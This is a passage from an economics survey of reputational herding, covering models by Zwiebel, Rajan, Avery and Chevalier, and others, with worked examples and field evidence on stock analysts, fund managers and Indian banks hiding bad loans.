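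Correlated mistakes also don't show whether herding depends on shared blame. Ottaviani and Sørensen consider it a strength of their version that it can explain why security analysts make similar errors without assuming a common flaw in their information. Managers with independent signals will be wrong together whenever the first few decisions mislead the rest.

Evidence on how evaluators judge managers would be more useful. If shared blame matters, a manager who is wrong alone should lose more reputation than an equally able manager who is wrong along with peers. If only the probability channel matters, both should lose the same amount. Observing managers who have conclusive evidence against the popular choice would also help. Those who expect to be judged on their own results should break away, while those who still follow the crowd may be counting on sharing the blame.

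If a board stops excusing shared mistakes, it removes the sharing-the-blame effect, but managers may still copy each other. In the independent example with α = 60%, the evaluator never excused shared mistakes, and B copied A's investment anyway. Asking for B's recommendation before B knows A's would prevent the copying in either case, so the board still would not know whether B had been hiding behind A or deferring to A's information.

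## Being judged against peers: standard practice as a benchmark

Asking for B's recommendation first helps only if B doesn't already know what everyone else does. In a trade with a standard method, every manager knows it and can follow it without waiting for someone else to go first. *Corporate Conservatism and Relative Compensation* (Zwiebel, 1995) argues that most managers may keep to the standard method even when a better one is available, because an evaluator can judge them more accurately if they use the same method as their peers.

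The evaluator in this model practises relative performance evaluation, which means judging a manager by comparison with peers instead of by results alone.

### When comparison is a sensible test

If a farm's harvest falls by a third, the manager may be at fault or there may have been too little rain. If the neighbouring farms lost half their harvest, drought is the more likely cause, and the manager seems to have coped rather well. Comparing the farms removes the effect of luck that they all share.

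However, the neighbours also have luck of their own, which the comparison brings in. Suppose the evaluator subtracts the average result of *n* peers from the manager's result. This removes the variance of shared luck, σ²(shared), and adds the variance of one firm's individual luck divided by the number of peers. The comparison therefore makes the judgement more accurate when

σ²(shared) > σ²(individual) / *n*

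If shared luck has a standard deviation of $4 million and individual luck one of $10 million, the variances are 16 and 100. Comparing the manager with a single peer removes the shared 16 but adds the peer's 100, so it is worse than no comparison. Comparison improves the judgement only with at least seven peers. *The Role of Common Risk in the Effectiveness of Explicit Relative Performance Evaluation* (2023) uses a simple model with the same trade-off, in which comparison helps only if the firms share enough risk.

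Boards do seem to judge managers against their peers. Devenow and Welch cite a 1989 study by Morck and colleagues, which linked the dismissal of top managers to a firm doing worse than its industry, rather than to the whole industry failing. *Relative Performance Evaluation for Chief Executive Officers* (Gibbons and Murphy, 1989) found that chief executives were more likely to get a raise and keep their jobs when their own firm did well, but that, for the same firm results, they were less likely to when the industry or the stock market did well. *Relative Performance Evaluation and the Peer Group Opportunity Set* (Bloomfield, Guay and Timmermans, 2021) used an algorithm to construct plausible peer groups and compared them with the ones firms actually chose. Most firms used peer comparison in a way that fits its purpose of sparing executives from risks outside their control, though some did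 not.

Comparing managers with their peers requires peers who face the same luck, and a firm that does something unusual may not have any. Albuquerque (2013), in *Do Growth-Option Firms Use Less Relative Performance Evaluation?*, found that firms with more growth options (opportunities for future investment) rely less on such comparisons. These firms can have trouble finding peers that share their risks. Zwiebel's model is about how this difficulty affects a manager's choice of method.

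### Three managers and a firing line

Suppose one manager in ten is strong, one in ten is weak and the rest are middling. A strong manager adds $6 million more to annual profit than the replacement a board could hire, a middling one adds $1 million more and a weak one adds $4 million less. The board dismisses any manager it estimates would add less than the replacement. These managers know how able they are, unlike those in Scharfstein and Stein's model, but their boards do not.

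Each manager can use the standard method or a new one that only their firm has. Luck changes the profit from any method by up to $10 million in either direction, with every amount equally likely. Everyone on the standard method has the same luck, while each new method has its own. A new method earns $2 million more on average, so it gives the firm at least as good a chance of reaching any profit target. Economists say it stochastically dominates the standard method. The board knows about the extra $2 million and deducts it when judging the manager.

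If a manager uses the standard method, the board can work out the shared luck from the peers' results and subtract it. The board then sees the manager's contribution exactly, so it keeps a middling manager and dismisses a weak one.

A manager who uses a new method has no such peers. After the deduction, a strong manager's result lies between −4 and 16 (in millions of dollars), and a weak one's between −14 and 6. Suppose the board expects only strong and weak managers to innovate. A result below −4 can only come from a weak manager, so the board dismisses the manager. A result between −4 and 6 is equally likely to come from either type, and the two types contribute 1 on average, so the board keeps the manager. A middling manager who innovated would get a result between −9 and 11, and a quarter of the time it would be below −4.

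| Manager | Chance of keeping the job, standard method | Chance of keeping the job, new method |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 100% | 100% |
| Middling | 100% | 75% |
| Weak | 0% | 50% |

A strong manager's job is safe with either method, so even a tiny share of the profits is enough reason to innovate. A weak manager has nothing to lose by innovating. A middling manager, whose ability is only just high enough to keep the job, would go from a secure position to a one-in-four chance of dismissal. If losing the job would cost this manager $1 million, the expected loss is $250,000, and only a bonus of more than 12.5% of the extra profit would make up for it. Most middling managers will therefore keep to the standard method, so the board was right about who would innovate.

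Eight in ten firms therefore give up $2 million a year each, even though the new method is no riskier for them than the old one and everyone agrees it is better. Boards could reassure their middling managers by promising not to dismiss them after a bad result, but the boards would then also keep more weak managers.

This result depends on the firing line. If there were no dismissals, pay rose in proportion to the board's estimate of the manager's contribution, and the board's expectations stayed the same, a middling manager could expect an estimate of $1 million with either method. That manager would have no reason to refuse the extra profit. A strong manager could expect an estimate of only $3.5 million after innovating, but $6 million with the standard method. Strong managers innovate in the example because they care about keeping their jobs, not about how far above the line they appear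 to be. Zwiebel assumes that pay drops suddenly when performance is low, and Hirshleifer and Teoh (2008), in their survey *Thought and Behavior Contagion in Capital Markets*, suggest the risk of being fired as a possible reason.

The standard method also owes its advantage to its popularity. Devenow and Welch explain that the benchmark becomes more accurate as more managers use the same technology. If every firm switched to the same new method at once, boards could compare the firms' results, and middling managers would be safe again. But none of those managers wants to switch before the others, so an industry can be stuck with an inferior method simply because it was adopted first.

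### Matching peers and beating them

Gibbons and Murphy note that comparison with peers also creates incentives to sabotage colleagues' results, to collude with colleagues in doing little work, and to look for jobs where the colleagues are inept. These don't involve copying, but they are all ways to influence the benchmark instead of one's own performance.

Whether comparison with peers leads managers to copy them depends on what is rewarded. In the example, the board punishes managers who fall behind and gives no prize for coming first. If there were a large prize, copying would be a poor strategy, because a manager who does exactly what the peers do cannot beat them. *Rocking the Boat* treats contracts that tie pay to performance relative to peers as tournaments. It finds that firms whose chief executives were losing partway through the evaluation period took more risk in the rest of it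 than firms whose chief executives were winning, especially near the end. This resembles the weak manager's gamble. But *Playing It Safe*, a conference paper on the same kind of contract, argues that these contracts draw executives' attention to the chosen peers, which would encourage imitation.

In *Take a Leaf out of Their Book* (Jie, Ma and Zhou, 2023), firms with less talented chief executives or poor results were more eager to follow their peers in taking risks. This fits badly with Zwiebel's model, in which the weakest managers deviate from their peers. Perhaps few of these executives were close enough to dismissal to gamble, or perhaps they copied their peers because they knew those peers were better informed. This report later covers tests on analysts and fund managers, whose individual choices are easier to observe.

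### Bankers who wait for company

Raghuram Rajan's explanation of the New England banks also depends on shared luck, but here the managers choose when to reveal a failure. In *Why Bank Credit Policies Fluctuate* (Rajan, 1994), bank managers have short horizons, so they care a lot about how they look now. A banker who learns that a borrower can't repay should stop lending and report the loss. They can instead lend the borrower more, which keeps the old loan looking healthy for a while but usually makes the eventual loss larger.

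Suppose that half of all bankers are able. In normal times, 10% of the able ones and 60% of the others have serious losses. In a slump, 80% and 90% do. Suppose also that hiding a loss bothers a banker as much as losing 30 points of reputation would, because hiding it will cause trouble later.

In normal times, if every banker hides losses, observers learn nothing from a clean report, and a banker's reputation stays at 50%. Most bankers with losses are less able, so admitting a loss lowers a banker's reputation by 36 points, to 14%, which makes hiding the better choice.

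Now suppose everyone knows there is a slump. If bankers report honestly, one who admits a loss has a reputation of 47%, and one with a clean report has 67%. Hiding a loss would gain a banker only 20 percentage points, too little to justify hiding it, so bankers admit their losses. Admitting a loss does little harm to the reputation of even a less able banker, because most able bankers are reporting losses too.

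But the evaluator may not know that a slump has begun. If the evaluator thinks there is only a 5% chance of one, a lone admission still reduces a banker's reputation to 18%, and bankers keep hiding their losses. Once enough banks have admitted losses to convince the evaluator that there is a slump, the rest can admit theirs at once. The model therefore produces a long silence and then a rush of bad news, but it doesn't explain the first admission, which could result from an inspection or a loss too large to hide.

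The banker's short horizon matters here, because a banker who minded the later trouble as much as losing 60 points of reputation would report losses even in normal times.

The same motive affects new lending. Hirshleifer and Teoh describe how bankers in the model relax their credit standards to make current earnings look better, then tighten them when the quality of borrowers declines. Sound businesses may then find it hard to borrow when the economy is already weak, so banks amplify the original shock.

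### New England and India

Rajan's evidence comes from the New England banking crisis of the early 1990s. Besides the long delay and sudden rush described earlier, Devenow and Welch report that when the Bank of New England increased its reserves against bad loans, the news also affected how people saw the loans of other local banks, as one would expect if the announcement revealed a regional problem. The finding does not rule out informational herding, and bank examiners may have put pressure on several banks at the same time. Evidence for herding in lending itself is also thin. Devenow and Welch mention a 1987 study by Jain and Gupta of loans to less developed countries, which found only weak signs of it, possibly because the data were limited.

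The first half of Rajan's argument, that bankers hide losses to look good, has stronger support from India. In 2015, when Rajan was governor of India's central bank, its inspectors examined commercial banks' books and made the banks disclose bad loans they had concealed. Flanagan and Purnanandam (2020), in *Why Do Banks Hide Losses?*, report that counting the hidden losses cut the banks' combined profits for 2016 and 2017 from over $9 billion to about $4 billion. Some banks had lent defaulting borrowers new money to repay old loans, as in Rajan's model.

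Banks hid more when foreign institutions, which rely more on published figures, held more of their shares. An increase of one standard deviation in foreign shareholding was associated with 27% more underreporting. The figure was 39% among private banks, whose managers earn much more, with a large part of it tied to performance. Government-controlled banks showed no such relationship. Banks that paid their chief executives more also hid more. These results are consistent with managers trying to impress evaluators who can't see the loans. They don't test whether bankers wait for one another to disclose, because the central bank forced all of them to do so.

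In *The Role of Bank CEOs In Zombie Lending During A Crisis*, Tantri (2024) studied what happens when an Indian government-controlled bank changes its chief executive during a crisis. These executives must retire at a fixed age, so the timing of the change doesn't depend on how the bank is doing. Banks with a new chief executive were less likely to bail out insolvent borrowers, which Tantri attributes to the newcomer's weaker incentive to do so. A newcomer can blame the old loans on a predecessor, and so doesn't need a slump as an excuse.

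Bad news can also cluster for reasons other than herding. *Peer performance and the asymmetric timeliness of earnings recognition* found that managers disclose bad news more promptly when their peers are doing poorly, as Rajan would predict. But the paper attributes this to investors' demand for information when an industry is in trouble, not to managers trying to share the blame.

### How these motives differ from sharing the blame

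All three explanations involve a manager who looks better in company, but the evaluator has different information in each and copying hides different things.

| | Scharfstein and Stein | Zwiebel | Rajan |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the evaluator sees | Both managers' decisions and whether the project was good | The manager's results and those of peers on the standard method | The losses that banks choose to report |
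| What copying conceals | The second manager's private signal | Nothing about ability, which becomes easier to see | Losses in normal times, and in a slump whose losses came from poor judgement |
| If everyone knows the usual practice is inferior | No reason to follow it | Most managers still follow it | Bankers still hide losses until a slump is obvious |

The last row shows most clearly how the first two differ. In Scharfstein and Stein's model, B copies A when nobody is yet certain which choice is right. If everyone knew that A's project would fail, private signals would no longer matter, and even a small share of the loss would persuade B to stay out. B could still join a project that only B knows will fail, as in the earlier example with proof. In Zwiebel's model, a middling manager may keep to the standard method even when everyone agrees that the new one is better, because the board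 still can't tell whether a poor result came from bad luck or a bad manager.

Rajan's bankers know that lending more to a hopeless borrower wastes money. The evaluator may know it too, but can't see the loans and so can't tell which banks are making them. Following the herd can hurt the firm in Scharfstein and Stein's model and help it in Rajan's. B's copying cost the firm about 8% in the earlier example, while a banker who joins a wave of admissions stops wasting the bank's money. Devenow and Welch therefore oversimplify when they write that herding benefits the firm in Scharfstein and Stein's model and harms it in Rajan's.

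*A Theory of Managerial Conservatism Arising From Private Information About Job Performance* (Stratton, 2026) reverses Zwiebel's view of what managers gain from following standard practice. In its model, managers prefer actions that reveal less about their ability, including those on which other managers herd. Only the current employer sees how well a manager performs. Suppose a manager earns $100,000, and a revealing project would show with equal probability that the manager is worth $120,000 or $80,000. After a bad result, the employer cuts the wage to $80,000. After a good one, no rival knows enough to offer more, so the manager might get only a quarter of the $20,000 increase, for a wage of $105,000. The average is $92,500, which is less than the $100,000 the manager would earn if the project revealed nothing.

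The two models differ on the effect of making managers' results public. In Stratton's model, other employers who could see these results would compete for the good managers, so managers would no longer have this reason to avoid projects that reveal their ability. In Zwiebel's model, publishing results would give boards a more accurate benchmark for the standard method, which could make middling managers even less willing to leave it.

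## Who follows and who breaks away

Managers know their own ability in Zwiebel's model but not in Scharfstein and Stein's, and this difference affects who copies. A manager with private reasons to be confident has less to fear from disagreeing with a peer, and one who knows they are weak has a reason to imitate strong managers.

According to Ottaviani and Sørensen, Trueman's *Analyst Forecasts and Herding Behavior* (1994) was the first paper to model experts who know their own ability. In the model, stock analysts forecast company earnings for clients who pay them according to how able they seem. Their forecasts are closer to what people already expected than their information justifies. The less able analysts also release forecasts similar to those that other analysts have announced.

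### Managers who know they are guessing

Suppose B knows whether B is able. As usual, half of all managers are able, and their signals are right 80% of the time, while other managers' signals are right 50% of the time. Signals are independent, and a good project earns 1 while a bad one loses 1. A has invested, so the project has a 65% chance of being good.

An able B should follow B's own signal, which is more reliable than A's. A less able B knows nothing useful and so has reason to copy A, but not every time. If all less able managers always copied, staying out would prove that a manager was able, and that manager would have a reputation of 100% even if staying out was the wrong decision. Less able managers would then want to stay out too.

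Ottaviani and Sørensen's comment describes the resulting equilibrium, in which less able managers randomise. With these numbers, they invest 61% of the time and stay out 39% of the time, and both choices give them an expected reputation of about 46%.

Less able managers can be described as herding or anti-herding, depending on what their choices are compared with. They side with A more often than they would if they followed their own meaningless signals, which resembles the imitation in Trueman's model. But their information justifies copying A every time, and they sometimes break away to look able. This is anti-herding, which means departing from a peer more than one's information justifies.

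Anti-herding wastes the information in A's decision. If able managers followed their signals and the others copied A, B's project would earn 0.375 on average. If everyone copied A, it would earn 0.30. In the equilibrium it earns 0.316, so the less able managers' displays of independence wipe out more than three quarters of the gain that the able managers' information could bring. Later investors also lose, because almost half of the managers who stay out are guessing and nobody can tell which ones.

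### How confident a manager must be

In *Herding over the career*, Avery and Chevalier (1999) studied how managers' private information about their own ability affects herding. Managers with no such information copy their peers, but those with enough of it "anti-herd", inefficiently going against their peers.

The comment restates their result in Scharfstein and Stein's set-up. Each manager privately receives a promising or unpromising hint about their own ability, such as a mentor's frank opinion. A manager with a promising hint is able with probability θ<sub>P</sub>, higher than the public reputation θ.

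Suppose B has a promising hint, disagrees with A, and manages to convince the evaluator of both facts. If able managers always see the same signal, the disagreement rules out the possibility that both are able, and B's expected reputation becomes

θ<sub>P</sub>(1 − θ) / (1 − θθ<sub>P</sub>)

If B copies A whatever the signal and the hint, B's reputation stays at θ. B therefore copies when the first figure is lower than the second, which happens when

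θ<sub>P</sub> < θ / [1 − θ(1 − θ)]

With θ = 1/2, the threshold is 0.5/0.75, or about 0.67.

If able managers' signals are conditionally independent, disagreement is a weaker sign of poor ability. An able B will disagree with A 41% of the time and a less able B 50% of the time, because able managers are right more often and so agree more often. B now copies only when

θ<sub>P</sub> < θ / [1 − θ(1 − θ)(1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*))]

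With *p* = 0.8, this threshold is 0.5/0.91, or about 0.55.

A manager whose signal puts the probability at 60% falls between the two thresholds. If signals are independent, this manager can follow their own signal. If able managers' signals coincide, the manager copies A despite thinking there is a 54% chance that A is wrong. Only shared blame can produce herding in this range.

The first threshold rises steeply with reputation. The hint must multiply the odds that B is able by 1/(1 − θ), which means doubling them when both managers have a reputation of 50%. When both have a reputation of 80%, the odds must rise fivefold, and B needs to be 95% sure of being able. Disagreeing with a highly regarded peer is risky for B's reputation because the evaluator is reluctant to believe that the peer is the weak one.

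Above the threshold, managers with promising hints break away. Some managers with unpromising hints also break away, for the same reason that the guessers in the earlier example sometimes stayed out.

If experience teaches managers more about their own ability than the evaluator knows, senior managers should be more willing than junior ones to break away from their peers. If the evaluator learns just as quickly, θ<sub>P</sub> never rises above θ, and a senior manager has as much reason to copy as a junior one.

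### Bold beginners and stubborn veterans

Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about age. In their model, a manager makes a series of investment decisions on one project and wants to look like a fast learner. The manager exaggerates their own information at first, but eventually becomes too conservative and unwilling to change the investment when new information arrives.

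A numerical example shows why. Suppose a manager has to estimate demand for a new product. Everyone initially expects sales of 100 units, and the true figure typically differs from this by 10. In each period, the manager gets a private reading of demand, with a typical error of 5 units for an able manager and 20 for a less able one. Managers know which type they are and weight each reading according to its accuracy. The table shows how far their best estimate typically moves each period (one standard deviation, in units).

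| | Able manager | Less able manager |
|---|---|---|
| After the first reading | 8.9 | 4.5 |
| After the second | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| After the third | 1.8 | 3.1 |

Able managers can put a lot of weight on their first reading of a situation, so they make one large move and have little to correct later. Less able managers start with a small move and have to keep adjusting. An evaluator who sees only the managers' estimates will therefore treat a bold start and few later changes as signs of ability. This gives any manager who wants to look able a reason to overstate the first reading and play down later ones.

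Managers' later stubbornness depends on the able ones learning most of what they need early. If able managers' information later improved much faster than other managers' did, a large change of mind would instead be a sign of ability.

The same numbers help to explain why concern for reputation makes some experts cautious and others bold. If the evaluator expects to hear a manager's first reading, an extreme report looks like an error, because less able managers' readings typically differ from 100 by 22 units and able managers' by only 11. Managers will therefore want to report something ordinary. If the evaluator expects a best estimate, an extreme figure suggests ability. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's examples, experts who know their ability move their reports towards the expected answer if the evaluator thinks they are reporting raw signals, although abler experts do so less. The same experts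 exaggerate if the evaluator thinks they are reporting their considered beliefs.

In Prendergast and Stole's model, the evaluator can work out what the manager knew even when the manager exaggerates. Exaggerating is costly to the manager, who has a direct stake in the investment as well as in reputation. As in Holmstrom's rat race, the distortion persists even though it deceives nobody, and the firm bears the cost.

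Concern for reputation can also distort when managers invest. *Investment Timing and Reputation* (Shahanaghi, 2024) describes a manager who wants a reputation for learning and must choose when to make an irreversible investment. The evaluator rewards both speed and accuracy, but accuracy gradually matters less, and the manager may invest too early or too late.

The two accounts of age are partly about different things. Avery and Chevalier's model is about a manager's distance from peers, while Prendergast and Stole's is about distance from prior expectations and the manager's own earlier decisions. A veteran analyst who ignores a rival's new forecast may be confident, as in the first model, or unwilling to revise an old opinion, as in the second. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (1998) report in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* that older analysts deviate more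 from consensus forecasts, which fits both models. Beginners' behaviour would be a better test, because they should stay close to the consensus in the first model and move too far from prior expectations in the second.

### When being right alone pays extra

The models so far assume that an able manager is worth the same to the evaluator whether or not the peer is also able. In *Herding and anti-herding*, Effinger and Polborn (2001) instead assume that an expert is most valuable when no other expert is able, because a client with two able analysts can play them off against each other. If being the only able expert is valuable enough, the second expert always opposes the first. Otherwise, herding may result.

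Suppose the market pays 1 for a manager who is one of two able managers, *V* for the only able manager, and nothing for a less able one. Able managers' signals coincide, and the evaluator takes B's decision at face value. The 1,600 pairs from the earlier example then give three ranges:

- If *V* is below 2.5, B prefers to agree with A even when B's signal contradicts A's.
- If *V* is between 2.5 and 10.7, B follows B's own signal.
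- If *V* is above 10.7, B prefers to oppose A even when their signals agree.

A moderate premium for being uniquely able therefore makes B honest, because it offsets the advantage of sharing the blame. A very large premium makes B always oppose A, so B's decision no longer depends on B's signal, just as when B herds. This harms the firm more than herding does, because a manager who always copies A is right 65% of the time, while one who always opposes A is right only 35% of the time.

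Ottaviani and Sørensen show that when signals are conditionally independent, experts who care about their reputation relative to rivals' behave much as they would if they had no rivals. They might try to stand out, however, if only the winner were rewarded.

In *Effects of Asymmetric Payoffs and Information Cost in Sequential Information Revelation Games*, Yoon (2007) finds similar behaviour without uncertainty about ability. Two forecasters each earn 1 if both are right and lose 1 if both are wrong. A forecaster who alone is right receives a larger reward, and one who alone is wrong receives a larger penalty. When the penalty exceeds the reward, the second forecaster always copies the first. When the reward exceeds the penalty, the second forecaster reports honestly if the information is good but contradicts the first if it is poor. For example, if the reward is 4, the penalty is 2 and each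 forecaster's signal is right less than about 56% of the time, the second forecaster contradicts the first even when both signals support the first's prediction.

Yoon considers it efficient that one of the two forecasters is then sure to be right. That would help a client who could wait for the result, but one who has to act beforehand can't tell which forecaster to believe.

A manager can also go against an adviser. In *Anti-herding and Strategic Consultation*, Levy (2004) models decision-makers who contradict advice too often, or don't ask for it, because they want to look competent.

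The example of managers who know whether they are guessing shows how this could happen. Let A be an adviser whose opinion is right 65% of the time, and let the evaluator see whether B has consulted A. An able B has an expected reputation of 54.9% after deciding alone and 54.5% after hearing the advice, because less able managers can use the same advice to look better. Able managers therefore slightly prefer not to ask. But if only less able managers asked, asking would reveal that they were less able, so they wouldn't ask either. The less able managers would then be right 50% of the time, although A's free advice would have raised that to 65%.

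### Does a good reputation make people bolder?

One view is that managers with good reputations are less likely to herd. The model in *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* predicts this because they have more confidence in their private signals and a bad result harms them less. *The delegated portfolio management problem* (2009) models financial intermediaries who invest other people's money. In its model, those with good reputations pay for private information under some conditions, while those with poor reputations copy others.

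By contrast, Yoon argues that people with a good reputation copy their peers because they have a lot to lose from a mistake and little to gain from another success. People without one have less to lose and more to gain, so they try to be different.

Scharfstein and Stein's model allows for both following and breaking away. Suppose A has a reputation of 50% and able managers see the same signal. If B disagrees openly, B can expect to lose 9 points from a starting reputation of 20%, 17 points from 50% and only 5 points from 95%. B has little to lose when B's reputation is very low, and when it is very high the evaluator tends to assume that A was the weak one. If managers also have a small share in the firm's profits, those with middling reputations should be the most reluctant to disagree.

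*Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2025) describes another reason for respected experts to be cautious, one that doesn't depend on peers. An expert recommends either a safe or a risky option. The client always accepts safe advice, and accepts risky advice more often from experts with better reputations. The result becomes visible only if the client takes the risk, so recommending the safe option leaves the expert's reputation unchanged, as doing nothing does in Holmstrom's model.

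The expert recommends the risky option only if its chance of success reaches a certain bar:

bar = loss / (gain + bonus + loss)

Here the gain is the change in reputation after a success, the loss is the change after a failure, and the bonus is any extra reward for success.

Suppose the evaluator expects able experts' risky proposals to succeed 80% of the time and other experts' 50% of the time, and there is no bonus. An expert with a reputation of 50% would gain 12 points from a success and lose 21 from a failure, so a risky option would need at least a 65% chance of success to be worth proposing. At a reputation of 80%, the expert would gain 6 points or lose 18, and the minimum rises to 74%. At a reputation of 20%, the minimum is 56%. Respected experts should therefore propose risky options less often and succeed more often when they do. A bonus for success worth 10 points of reputation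 would lower the first two minimums to 50% and 53%.

Lukyanov and Vlasova attribute the higher bar partly to visibility, since clients follow respected experts' advice more often and so see more of their failures. But this effect cancels out in their proof, because being followed more often raises the chances of a gain and of a loss in the same proportion. The result depends entirely on the assumption that the harm from failure grows relative to the benefit of success as reputation rises. They acknowledge that respected experts could take more risks if successes became more revealing at high reputations.

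The bars in the example also assume that the evaluator ignores how selective the experts are. If the evaluator accounted for this and pay were proportional to reputation, the bar would keep rising, as the threshold did in Holmstrom's last example, unless a bonus stopped it.

The experts in this model don't know their own ability. Chen's *Career Concerns and Excessive Risk Taking* shows that managers who do know theirs invest too much in risky projects, regardless of how their pay varies with reputation. A plausible reason is that able managers welcome a test of their ability, so managers who avoid risky projects look less able.

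The models' predictions about seniority and reputation therefore differ mainly because they rest on different assumptions about what managers know about themselves and which choice is cautious. The cautious choice can be to copy a peer, to stick with one's own earlier decision, or to pick an option that leaves no visible result.

| Model | More likely to copy or play safe | More likely to break away |
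|---|---|---|
| Scharfstein and Stein | Anyone who decides second and is unsure of their own ability | Nobody |
| Trueman | Analysts who know they are less able | Analysts who know they are able |
| Avery and Chevalier | Managers unsure of their ability, probably juniors | Managers with strong private evidence of ability, probably seniors, and some who imitate them |
| Prendergast and Stole | Seniors, who stick to their own earlier decisions | Juniors, who exaggerate their own information |
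| Zwiebel | Middling managers who know they are middling | Strong and weak managers who know what they are |
| Effinger and Polborn | Anyone, if being the only able expert is worth little extra | Anyone, if it is worth a great deal extra |
| Levy | Decision-makers with no need to look able | Decision-makers who want to look able without help |
| Yoon | People with a high reputation | People with a low reputation |
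| *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* and *The delegated portfolio management problem* | People with a low reputation | People with a high reputation |
| Lukyanov and Vlasova | Experts with a high reputation, usually seniors | Experts with a low reputation, usually juniors |
| Chen | Managers unsure of their ability | Managers who know their ability |

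## Evidence from analysts, fund managers and forecasters

Most field tests of these models study people who work in finance, because their decisions are frequent, public and easy to compare. Stock analysts at brokerage houses publish forecasts of companies' earnings, and the companies later report the actual figures. Researchers call the average of the current forecasts the consensus, and they call a forecast far from it bold. Mutual funds disclose their holdings, so researchers can estimate what each fund bought and sold. But outsiders can't see what an analyst or manager privately believed, so copying is hard to prove.

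### Why similar decisions prove little

If ten analysts cut their forecasts on the same day, the published figures don't show whether they copied one another or read the same announcement.

Staying close to the consensus can also make a forecast more accurate when an analyst has weak information. Suppose a senior analyst's own estimate is as accurate as the consensus, a junior analyst's typically misses by twice as much, and the errors are unrelated. To be as accurate as possible, the senior analyst should put a weight of one half on their own estimate and the junior one fifth, with the rest on the consensus. If both privately estimate a figure 10 cents above the consensus, the senior will publish a forecast 5 cents above it and the junior 2 cents above it. A researcher who measured only the distance from the consensus would conclude that juniors herd, although neither analyst cares about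 reputation.

A good test therefore needs a measure of what people believed, or an event that changed their reputation but not their ability. Researchers can also study how evaluators treat people who stand out. This can show that people have a motive to copy, but not that they act on it.

### What happens to people who stand out

Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced stock analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after inaccurate forecasts. For a given level of accuracy, they were also more likely to lose their jobs after bold forecasts.

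Chevalier and Ellison (1999), in *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers*, found something similar among 453 people who each ran an American share fund alone at the start of 1992, 1993 or 1994. They followed the managers' later careers and counted managers as terminated if they lost their fund and then either disappeared from the industry data or moved to a smaller fund. Terminations made up 15.5% of the 1,320 yearly observations, and promotions less than 3%.

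For young managers, the risk of termination fell steeply as returns rose from poor to average, but very little after that. This alone gives them a reason to play safe and puts them in much the same position as Zwiebel's middling manager. Suppose a young manager has a 30% chance of termination after trailing the market by five points, 12% after matching it and 10% after beating it by five. Making unusual bets that are equally likely to beat or trail the market by five points, instead of matching it, would raise the manager's risk from 12% to 20%, even though the average return would be the same.

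Chevalier and Ellison also found that, at a given level of performance, young managers were more likely to lose their jobs if their fund's mix of industries was far from the average for funds with the same objective. The same was true if the fund had an unusual level of risk unrelated to the market as a whole.

Jiang and Verardo (2018), in *Does Herding Behavior Reveal Skill?*, estimate the size of such a penalty in later data. They measured how closely each fund's trades followed those of institutional investors in the previous quarter, and estimated how likely its manager was to disappear from the data by the next quarter. They then compared the tenth of managers who followed the crowd most with the tenth who followed it least, holding past performance and other characteristics equal.

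| Managers | Followed the crowd most | Followed it least |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.2% | 5.5% |
| Less experienced | 5.1% | 7.4% |
| More experienced | 4.0% | 4.4% |

The penalty falls almost entirely on less experienced managers, as one would expect if evaluators have already made up their minds about the others.

But a manager who left to start a hedge fund would also disappear from the data and count as terminated, and talented people do leave. In *Consequences of Winning*, a dissertation on award-winning stock analysts, Liyue Yan traced the careers of about 3,000 analysts and found that winners were 30% to 40% more likely than comparable non-winners to become entrepreneurs. If confident managers both trade against the crowd and leave for something better, the figures above overstate the penalty.

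Employers may also have a reason unrelated to shared blame to distrust inexperienced analysts who make bold forecasts. A few years of forecasts measure ability imprecisely, and less able people's estimates tend to be more extreme, as in the earlier example of estimating demand. An employer could therefore treat unusual forecasts as a further sign of weak ability, even when judging each analyst alone.

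The direction of a bold forecast matters to an analyst's career too. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, tracked the forecasts of about 12,000 analysts and their moves between more and less prestigious brokerage houses from 1983 to 2000. Extremely inaccurate analysts were 62% more likely than others to move down, and extremely accurate ones were 52% more likely to move up. Among equally accurate analysts, those whose forecasts were mostly above the consensus were 38% less likely to move down and 90% more likely to move up.

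Hong and Kubik's explanation is that optimistic analysts help to promote shares, which brings their employers trading commissions and investment banking business. Accuracy mattered less, and optimism more, when the analyst's employer was underwriting the company's shares, and also during the stock market boom of the late 1990s. They mention Merrill Lynch, where Jonathan Cohen relied on valuation models and would not go along with companies' own projections. After he left, Henry Blodget, who was happy to follow them, took over. So an analyst who departs from the consensus, or stays close to an optimistic one, may be doing so to please an employer, without thinking about how able they look.

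### Experience and copying

Inexperienced people tend to stay closer to their peers. Hong and colleagues found that inexperienced analysts deviated less from the consensus, and Chevalier and Ellison found that younger fund managers held more conventional portfolios. Jiang and Verardo report that Owen Lamont's 2002 study of macroeconomic forecasters found more herding among younger forecasters than older ones. In *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, Clement and Tse (2005) classified analysts' earnings forecasts as herding or bold, and found that experienced analysts were more likely to make bold ones.

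These results favour Avery and Chevalier's account of seniority over Prendergast and Stole's, which predicts that beginners will exaggerate. However, inexperienced analysts revised their forecasts more often, which better fits Prendergast and Stole's account, in which veterans are reluctant to change their minds. Hong and colleagues also found that inexperienced analysts were less likely to publish early. They may have been waiting to see what others said, or may just have needed longer to work out an answer.

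Much of the pattern could come from weak information rather than worry about reputation. In Clement and Tse's data, boldness also rose with an analyst's past accuracy and the size of the brokerage house, and fell with the number of industries the analyst covered. An analyst who covers five industries probably knows less about each company than one who covers only one, and should rely more on the consensus. A junior analyst with a poor record at a small firm should too, even if nobody will judge the forecast.

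The effect of experience can also be very small. On Jiang and Verardo's herding measure, a score of 100% would mean roughly that a fund's trades mirrored institutions' trades in the previous quarter. The average fund scored 2.4%, with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. An increase of one standard deviation in a manager's experience was associated with a score only about 0.14 percentage points lower. Experience therefore does very little to predict whether a particular manager will follow the crowd.

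Circumstances can reverse the pattern. Yin and Zhang's *Tournaments of Financial Analysts* treats analysts as competitors for promotion and a place in an annual ranking. In its data from 1991 to 2007, analysts who were behind partway through the year were more likely than those who were ahead to become bolder in the rest of it. The difference was larger near the end of the period and among inexperienced analysts. A beginner whose position is safe may stay near the consensus, while one who is losing has reason to gamble, like the weak manager in Zwiebel's model. Studies that average over both kinds of beginner will not show this difference.

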